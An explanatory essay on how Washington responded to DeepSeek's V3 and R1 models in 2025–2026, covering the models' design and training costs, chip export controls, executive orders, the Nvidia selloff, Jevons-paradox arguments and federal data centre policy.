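# Washington's policy response to DeepSeek, 2025–2026

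## What DeepSeek released and where US policy stood before it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. In December 2024 it published V3, a large language model. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, it released R1, which builds on V3 and writes out its reasoning on hard problems before it answers. Both models were free to download, and DeepSeek reported training V3 for less than $6 million. Within a week US technology shares fell sharply. For two years after this market and political reaction, the DeepSeek shock, US officials and legislators cited the company in arguments over chip exports, app bans, data centres, safety rules and talks with China. Whether DeepSeek caused any new policy steps or only supplied a reason for steps already planned depends on what the company had achieved and what Washington was doing before R1 appeared.

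### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, an algorithmic trading hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, co-founded in 2015. The think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), traces the company's engineering skill to that origin. Such trading firms run their own data centres and compete over billionths of a second, so they hire people who can get the most speed out of hardware. US AI laboratories recruit from the same pool.

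High-Flyer also had the hardware. By Liang's account, it grew from a single GPU (the type of chip that trains and runs most AI models) to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it held more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chip. Only four other companies in China had as many, all of them large technology firms. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), an analysis from the semiconductor consultancy SemiAnalysis, dates the A100 purchase to 2021, before any US limit applied to such chips. High-Flyer spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and funded it alone because outside investors saw no business model in it. By January 2025 DeepSeek had about 150 employees.

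### How the two models work

V3's low cost came from several design choices described in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The most important is called a mixture of experts. Most layers of the model contain many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a handful of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion for each token, so processing a token takes about as much computation as in a model one-eighteenth the size. Such models waste capacity if the router keeps choosing the same experts. Earlier designs corrected this with a penalty during training, which could make the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small bias to the router's score for each expert, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is idle.

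V3 also saves memory when it is in use. While a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and the record grows with the conversation. V3 compresses this record using a technique called latent attention, which Patel and colleagues estimate shrinks it by about 93%. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic in eight-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster than the usual sixteen-bit ones. It scheduled the work so that its 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips exchanged data while they were calculating, because the H800, which Nvidia designed for China to fit US limits, calculates as fast as the H100 sold elsewhere but transfers data between chips more slowly. Patel and colleagues note that American laboratories already used eight-bit training but were interested in latent attention.

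R1 belongs to a newer class, the reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of intermediate work, tries approaches, checks them and only then gives its answer. OpenAI had announced the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the method. DeepSeek published its own, in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Starting from V3's base model, the researchers posed problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had the model attempt each one 16 times. A program scored the attempts, for example by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Each attempt then received an "advantage":

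A = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If four of 16 attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less so. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but over some 10,000 rounds its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and words of self-correction such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek then produced R1 by adding a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training.

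R1 came close to o1 without clearly passing it. In DeepSeek's own comparison, R1 scored 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on graduate-level science questions, and 65.9% to o1's 63.4% on a coding test. Patel and colleagues add that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month earlier and that hardly anyone noticed. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee, Greg Allen judged the company's January models to be level with the best American models of the previous summer. Allen, who also wrote the CSIS report, thought the press coverage was out of proportion to the technical achievement. He attributed the coverage partly to users of free chatbots seeing a model reason on screen for the first time.

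Unlike o1, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. OpenAI kept o1's parameters on its own servers, where it could charge for access, watch for misuse and cut off customers. Neither DeepSeek nor a government could do any of that with a downloaded copy. DeepSeek also passed R1's reasoning ability on to six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, including R1's outputs. Two of the six were built on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. By September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, more than any other open-weight model there.

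### The $5.576 million figure

The $5.576 million training cost for V3 that made DeepSeek famous is the company's own figure. Training on each trillion tokens of text took 3.7 days on 2,048 H800 chips, or 180,000 chip-hours. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. Two later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour. The cost of training R1 became public only in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper.

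| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |
| **Both models** | **2,935,000** | **$5.870 million** |

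The $294,000 that headlines gave as the price of R1 therefore covers only turning V3, an existing model, into a reasoning model. It excludes the cost of V3 itself.

The *Technical Report* acknowledges the main omission from the cost figure, which is earlier research and the trial runs that tested designs, algorithms and data. Any failed attempts would fall under that heading. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of owning the chips, because it is based on a rental price and covers only two months of a cluster that DeepSeek had to have all year. The post-training line has a less obvious gap. DeepSeek taught the finished V3 to reason partly by distilling an early model of the R1 series, and 5,000 hours could hardly have covered training that model as well if it cost anything like R1. Allen mistakenly told Congress that the figure left out post-training altogether, but post-training accounts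 for only $10,000 of the total.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's spending run to hundreds of times the famous figure. Patel and colleagues believed that the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20). They estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total and $944 million to operate, and were confident that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date. These estimates come from a consultancy with industry sources and cover machines that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer and uses for trading, research and serving customers. Outside estimates for V3 alone range from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

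The small figure and the large ones are compatible because the first covers one successful training run, while the others cover a laboratory, or the part of it that V3 used. Commentators caused confusion by comparing the cost of DeepSeek's single run with the entire budgets of American companies. A fairer comparison narrows the gap considerably. Patel and colleagues estimated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a somewhat older model from the American company Anthropic that DeepSeek compared with V3, cost tens of millions of dollars. They also estimated that the computing needed for a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. CSIS, using an estimate of threefold, concluded that cheaper models had arrived on schedule and that the surprise was that they came from China.

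Patel and colleagues were less persuasive about R1. They noted that the January paper did not say how much computing R1 took, and inferred that DeepSeek had withheld the figure because it would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 hours, about a twentieth of V3's total. That figure is self-reported and leaves out preliminary experiments on a smaller model, but it does not support the idea of a vast hidden training run.

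### The chip controls

US limits on China's access to chips began well before DeepSeek existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the Commerce Department in Trump's first term limited access mainly by blacklisting individual Chinese firms, especially the telecoms company Huawei. On 7 October 2022, under President Joe Biden, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, extended the limits to China as a whole. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a government export licence to ship advanced AI chips there, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS justified the rule by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

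The rule applied to a chip only if it exceeded two limits at once, one on processing power and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia got around the rule by keeping the processing power and slowing the links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which turned the A100 into the A800 and the H100 into the H800. Officials had expected a redesign to take years, but according to CSIS, Nvidia could make an A800 by blowing fuses already present on a finished A100. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, yet BIS did not act until October 2023.

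BIS then replaced the link-speed test with one for performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size, according to National Law Review. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau as saying that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that made the change, took effect on 17 November 2023 and also widened the list of countries covered. Nvidia responded with the H20, a weaker chip built to fit the new limits. Nvidia had sold more than $9 billion of products to China, including A800s and H800s, in the year to the end of October 2023.

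DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China for about a year. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the restrictions. It is less clear whether DeepSeek also used H100s, which no Chinese company could legally buy. Patel and colleagues believed that it had about 10,000 of them, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on them. But the analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that DeepSeek's engineers had worked hard to get around slow links, a problem that H100 owners do not have. CSIS accepts his argument as good evidence that H800s were enough for V3, but notes that it does not rule out other chips elsewhere in the company.

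V3 and R1 were thus a poor test of the controls in force when they came out. They showed what a skilled Chinese laboratory could do with hardware sold after the 2022 rule took effect but before the US closed its loophole. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's success to the delayed effect of that loophole.

BIS kept tightening export controls until the last week of Biden's term. In December 2024 it restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and blacklisted 140 more Chinese entities. On 15 January 2025 it issued what Allen calls the Foundry Rule, to stop Chinese designers from using shell companies to have advanced chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer.

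The most ambitious measure was the AI diffusion rule of 13 January, which extended licensing to most of the world to stop China from obtaining chips or computing power through third countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the terms. Buyers in 18 close allies faced no limit. Most other countries could import up to 50,000 advanced GPUs each, or 100,000 if their governments signed an agreement with Washington, and companies that met security standards could get much larger allowances of their own. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for exports to China, Russia and North Korea. The rule also controlled the export of the most advanced closed models' parameters, but it left developers free to publish open weights, so it would not have stopped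 an American company that had built R1 from releasing it as DeepSeek did.

None of this was binding yet. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, exporters had 120 days from publication to comply, which put the deadline in mid-May and left the decision to Trump. Nvidia was already attacking the rule as "sweeping overreach", and Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) doubted that it would survive the change of president.

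### Safety policy, the Geneva meeting and Trump's promises

Biden's main domestic AI measure was Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. It also directed dozens of agencies to work on issues ranging from biological weapons to discrimination. Neither the order nor any law passed by Congress required anyone to get approval before releasing a model.

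The reporting threshold was well above what V3 required. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token, which for V3 means 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one-thirtieth of the threshold. An American company could have trained V3 without reporting it to the government under that provision. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore raised questions about safety rules based on compute (the processing power used to train or run a model), as well as about chip controls.

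The AI Safety Institute did the technical work. The Commerce Department had set it up within NIST, its standards agency, soon after the order. The institute developed tests for dangerous abilities, and in August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release. It could advise the companies but had no power to block a model's release.

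Washington had held one government meeting with China devoted to AI. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to it at their summit in California in November 2023, the same month both countries signed the Bletchley declaration, a general statement on AI risks. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, with Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department leading the American side. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported beforehand that no concrete results were expected, and the talks produced none. The two sides explained how they approached AI risk. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese protested against American "restrictions and pressure", as Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites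 'misuse' of AI by China*. The newsletter Geopolitechs judged from the Chinese account that the two sides had reached very limited consensus and no agreement.

*U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quotes Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, as saying the talks would count as a success if they continued. They did not continue under Biden. He and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the two governments had still not held a second round of AI talks when R1 came out, eight months after the first. Because the talks had already stopped, their later absence is weak evidence that DeepSeek drove the two governments apart.

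The push to build faster had also begun. On 14 January 2025 Biden signed an order to open federal land to AI data centres and the power plants to supply them. Trump had promised to go further and drop the safety rules. The Republican platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal Order 14110, which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. In December Trump named the venture investor David Sacks to oversee AI and cryptocurrency policy. He had made no comparable commitment on chips. The law firm DLA Piper thought that keeping advanced models from foreign adversaries might prove a rare point of agreement between the two administrations (*Commerce Department unveils new rules on responsible diffusion of artificial intelligence technology*, 2025). Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January, within hours of taking office and a week before the fall in technology shares.

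## January 2025: the Nvidia selloff and the first arguments in Washington

Investors took a week to react to R1. Over the weekend of 25 and 26 January 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, to $118.58. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The previous record, $279 billion, was also Nvidia's, set in September 2024. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) gives the exact fall in the share price as 16.86%, which implies a market value of about $3.5 trillion the Friday before.

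Shares in other suppliers of AI hardware and data centres fell too. Broadcom, the other big American maker of AI chips, also lost 17%, and Oracle, a partner in the Stargate data centre project that Trump had announced the previous week, lost 14%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 3.1%. Yet the Dow Jones index of large established companies ended the day higher, according to Channels TV's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600bn In Value As Chinese AI Firm Jolts Shares* (2025), so investors were not selling shares in general. They feared that if a good model cost less than $6 million to train, technology companies would buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024 because investors expected heavy chip buying to continue.

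### The first statements

Trump spoke about DeepSeek that evening, at a dinner for House Republicans at his golf resort in Miami. His remarks on it fill less than one of the 20 pages in the official transcript on GovInfo. He called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" but also welcomed it. He said that if the cheaper method was real, "and nobody really knows if it is", American companies would use it too and spend less for the same result. He announced nothing in response, though he recalled revoking Biden's AI order the week before and repeated a plan for tariffs of up to 100% on foreign chips, most of which come from Taiwan. In *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said such tariffs would make American data centres much more expensive to build.

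David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted the same day that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But Trump had planned to revoke it before R1 came out, so DeepSeek could only justify the decision afterwards. Sacks argued that the order had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Training a model like V3 also would not have triggered the order's reporting requirement.

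On Tuesday 28 January the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Biden's administration "sat on their hands" while China developed the model. According to The Hill, she also said that the National Security Council was looking into the model's possible security risks.

By Wednesday senators of both parties were commenting, and Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) quotes several who doubted DeepSeek's claims. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether the model was as powerful as the company said. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying, but thought that the technology, if real, was "good news" because American companies could build on an open model. Warner saw security concerns in open models but conceded that nobody could reverse their spread.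 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, said that Biden's AI policies had "impeded" American leadership, whereas Leavitt blamed the Biden administration for failing to restrain a Chinese company. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought the country was already on the right track.

The Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, agreed that America had to lead in AI, according to FGS Global, a consultancy. But NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* found members of Congress alarmed and unable to agree on a response. Outside observers also could not tell how the shock would affect White House policy. The law firm Mintz (2025) thought it called Trump's hands-off approach to AI into question, whereas Sacks had taken it as proof that the approach was right.

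### Whether the chip controls had failed

The sharpest disagreement was over export controls. Several critics said R1 showed the controls had failed, but some wanted looser controls and others tighter ones.

On 29 January, Brookings made the case for loosening export controls in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). It argued that American engineers had so many chips that they felt little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers could not simply add more of the best hardware and so found ways to train models with less of it. Once China learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. Brookings added that Chinese companies could already get around the controls by buying chips on the black market or using computing power in other countries. It wanted Washington to rely on domestic investment and light regulation.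 Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors and states that donations did not influence the piece.

This account is partly right, since DeepSeek's engineers did have to work around the H800's slow links. But V3's mixture of experts and compressed memory save money on any chip, and American companies had reasons to want those savings too. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have a serious effect. A shortage that small is a weak explanation for a burst of invention, although DeepSeek's own shortage could have been worse than the national average. Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, had said in 2024 that the best Chinese developers needed about twice the computing power of Western ones for the same performance, according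 to CyberScoop's *Tech experts recommend full steam ahead on US export controls for AI*. That was before V3 came out but after nearly two years of controls, so scarcity had not yet made Chinese developers more efficient than Western ones.

Brookings also underrated how fast efficient methods spread. DeepSeek published its own, so American companies could apply them to far more chips.

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued the opposite case in a letter to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Lutnick had said in January that DeepSeek appeared to have misappropriated American technology, according to BusinessWorld. The senators called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published. They meant that the Commerce Department had bowed to corporate lobbying and left the H800 loophole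 open too long. The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) reported the letter on 3 February and described it as a populist appeal. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had already asked the White House on 30 January to consider controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on, in their *Letter to NSA Waltz Calling For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025).

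Warren and Hawley were right about the delay, which CSIS also considered decisive. But a quicker fix might not have stopped DeepSeek, because High-Flyer already had its 10,000 A100s. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H800 and lacks the eight-bit arithmetic that V3 relied on, but a cluster of that size could still have trained a similar model in a few months.

### Amodei's defence of the controls

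Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the critics most fully in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had an interest in the outcome because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier. He accepted the reported training cost but denied that it was surprising.

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a margin equivalent to about a factor of two in training cost. Together, these factors would explain V3 costing up to eight times less than Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3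 was no cheaper than expected from the trend and its lower quality.

The fourfold annual rate is the weak point in Amodei's argument. The only measured rate he gives is 1.68-fold a year, from a paper his team published in 2020. At that rate, the expected discount would be only about threefold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. He had reasons to assume a higher rate, since the 2020 figure left out better hardware and he thought progress had sped up since. Patel and colleagues and CSIS also used rates close to his. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, later found that the price of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That price is for running models, not training them, but the finding makes a rapid general decline hard to dispute, so Amodei's broad point holds. His stronger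 claim, that V3 was "on-trend at best", depends on a guessed rate of decline and on a cost that Anthropic has not disclosed exactly.

He then argued that chips would still decide the race. Companies spend the money they save through efficiency on more training, he wrote, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. He considered R1 an expected result from talented engineers with a fairly large cluster. He thought the controls would matter at the next scale up, since smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion.

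The 50,000 chips complicate Amodei's argument as well as his opponents'. If DeepSeek was not much shorter of hardware than its American rivals, scarcity did not drive its inventions, but the controls had not yet held it back much either. Amodei took the mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s as evidence that the controls were "actually working", because without them DeepSeek would have owned only the best chips. The mixture shows that the rules changed what DeepSeek bought, but not that they slowed its research. To establish that, one would have to know, as Greg Allen of CSIS put it to a House committee, where China's industry would be under a different American policy.

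Evidence from 2026 supports Amodei's claims about chips more than his claims about their consequences. Trade records are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That sum, which covers only one route, falls between the amount he thought would be easy to hide and the amount he thought would be hard to hide. Brookings expected China's own chips to close the gap eventually, but they have not done so. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the November 2026 capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

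The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In October 2026, it placed the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models. The large lead in chips has so far produced a lead of months in models, smaller than the commanding lead Amodei thought possible by 2027.

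### The Jevons paradox

Amodei's claim that companies spend what they save resembles an argument the English economist William Stanley Jevons made in *The Coal Question* (1865). Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after engineers built steam engines that needed less of it, because cheaper power made it worth using engines in many more places. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on X as the selloff began, and predicted that AI use would soar as the technology became cheaper. Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and his argument gave its investors a reason to think the money was well spent. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor similarly told clients that progress of this kind would leave the industry "wanting more compute, not less" and recommended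 buying Nvidia shares, NBC DFW reported. Amodei's case for denying chips to China also relied on demand for them continuing to grow. Trump had assumed the opposite when he told House Republicans that companies would now spend less.

Which of them was right depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If e is the same at every price, use is proportional to P^(−e), where P is the price. Spending is price times use, so it is proportional to P^(1−e). When the price falls to a tenth, spending is multiplied by 10^(e−1).

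| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

The last column also shows the number of chips in use if the price fell because each task needs only a tenth of the computing. At an elasticity of 0.5, the industry needs only a third of its chips, as the sellers of Nvidia shares feared. At 1.5, it needs three times as many. The Jevons argument holds only if the elasticity is above one, and Nadella gave no estimate of it.

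Even a high elasticity would not show that investors were wrong to sell Nvidia. A share price depends on the profits investors expect, and in January 2025 they already expected enormous growth. Demand for computing could rise while Nvidia's shares fell if customers switched to chips from Google or Broadcom, competition cut Nvidia's margins, or growth was slower than investors had expected. Amodei called the 17% fall "baffling", but his argument was about the industry's total spending.

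The paradox doesn't settle the policy questions either. Both Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, and Amodei, who wants to stop it, can cite strong demand in support. Strong demand also doesn't imply that data centres need government help, since an industry whose customers buy more every time prices fall needs it less.

### Demand for chips after R1

Nvidia's 2026 financial year began on the day of the selloff. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $215.9 billion for that year, up 65% from about $131 billion the year before. Growth then sped up, and revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 reached $115.8 billion. That was about twice as much as a year earlier and nearly nine-tenths of the revenue for the whole financial year before the selloff. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of the quarter's revenue.

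In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter across the industry, including chips from Nvidia and other makers, had also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months. The estimate measures computing power, so it can rise when chips improve even if spending doesn't. Cantor's forecast was right, while the fear of "peak spending" and Trump's expectation that companies would spend less were wrong.

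This does not show that cheaper AI caused the growth. The 2.5-fold annual rate covers 2024 as well as the period after R1, and is well below the sixfold growth of 2023. Epoch saw some signs of a further slowdown, though they were not statistically significant, and reported no jump after R1. Better models gave customers new uses for AI, and rival companies kept building for fear of falling behind. Both would have raised spending even at constant prices.

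Nvidia's revenue growth is not enough to estimate the elasticity, because the result will be above one whenever revenue grows while prices fall, whatever caused the growth. If all of Nvidia's 65% growth came from a fourfold fall in the price of AI, then 4^(e−1) = 1.65 and the elasticity, e, is about 1.36. With a ninefold fall it is about 1.23, and with a 900-fold fall about 1.07. A real test would require knowing how much customers would have spent on chips had AI not become cheaper.

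## Data centre pledges presented as an answer to DeepSeek

Washington's two large data centre initiatives of January 2025 came before the fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January. Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January, six days before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion building programme, at the White House on 21 January, the day after the release. DeepSeek could not have prompted either plan, though officials and executives later defended such spending as necessary to win a race.

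### The plans of January 2025

In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank presented Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The first funders were OpenAI, SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Trump promised more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately", according to Just Security. The announcement mentions "American leadership in AI" but not China.

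Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, started long before the White House event. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to May 2024. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer, Crusoe, applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant there five months before the event, and that Texas approved the permit in six days.

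Biden's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites on their own land. Companies would lease the land and build data centres for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, with full operation by the end of 2027. They had to pay all the costs, buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate the models they developed there for national security risks. Biden justified the hurry by citing "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead". He did not name China, but he was describing AI as a race before anyone in Washington was talking about R1.

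### What executives and officials said afterwards

Executives had to address DeepSeek directly because their investors were asking about it, and Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Andy Jassy each defended plans they already had. On 27 January Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 on X and wrote that more compute was "more important now than ever before". Two days later Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that it was too early to judge what DeepSeek meant for spending, but that he still expected heavy investment to be an advantage. On 6 February Jassy told Amazon's investors that cheaper technology had never led customers to spend less on technology overall.

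Chris Wright, Trump's energy secretary, repeatedly described AI development as a race and twice compared it to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure* reports that Wright said there, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project Two." He also warned that the country could lose the race "if we don't get energy right". On 3 April he called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". In March 2026 he was still promising that federal land would help the United States win "the AI race". He named neither DeepSeek nor China in any of these remarks.

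### Federal land

Wright's April remark accompanied *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (Department of Energy, 2025), in which his department listed 16 of its sites and asked developers how they would use them. This was a request for information and changed no law. Using federal sites was Biden's idea, with the same target of operation by the end of 2027, and Bisnow's *DOE Announces Plan For Data Centers On Federal Land* described the plan as a Biden-era initiative moving forward. The department's announcement mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. The department based it on two of Trump's orders. He signed one of them, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, on 23 January, also before the selloff.

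In July the department chose four of the sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The programme's largest project so far is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio that was on the list of 16 (CBS News, *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*) but not among the four. In March 2026 the government announced a 10-gigawatt data centre development there with SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

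The Portsmouth project stems more from Trump's trade policy than from DeepSeek. According to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (Department of Energy, 2026), Japan is providing $33.3 billion for its gas plants, part of the $550 billion it agreed to invest in the United States in a trade deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the deal, and no official quoted in the announcement mentioned China. The department leases the federal part of the land to an affiliate of SB Energy, which also pays to speed up the site's clean-up. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, later than first planned. At Paducah, the energy company NextEra and the investor Brookfield had only early plans in July 2026.

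### The permitting order of July 2025

Trump's order of 23 July, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), went further. It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, along with the power lines, power plants and chip factories that serve them. A project qualifies if, for example, its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.

The order mainly targets environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the effects of a "major Federal action", which can include funding a private project. Trump told agencies to presume that aid covering less than half of a project's cost gives them too little control to make it a major federal action. A company could thus take a federal loan for 40% of its costs without the loan by itself triggering a review. He also ordered new exemptions for work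 that normally does little environmental harm, faster permit timetables, and changes to rules under the clean air and water laws. The Commerce Department was to offer loans, grants and tax incentives, though the order depends on money that Congress has already provided. A president cannot amend statutes by order, so most of these steps had to wait for the agencies to act.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order took effect immediately, ending the requirements for clean power and for agreements with the AI Safety Institute. The new order's list of power sources includes gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants but not wind or solar. The revocation moved policy toward acceleration, meaning faster building and use of AI, and away from safety testing. It had little practical effect on testing because the Energy Department named its four sites only the next day and had not yet invited bids. Neither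 China nor DeepSeek appears in the order. Trump's stated aim was to move the United States "further into the lead".

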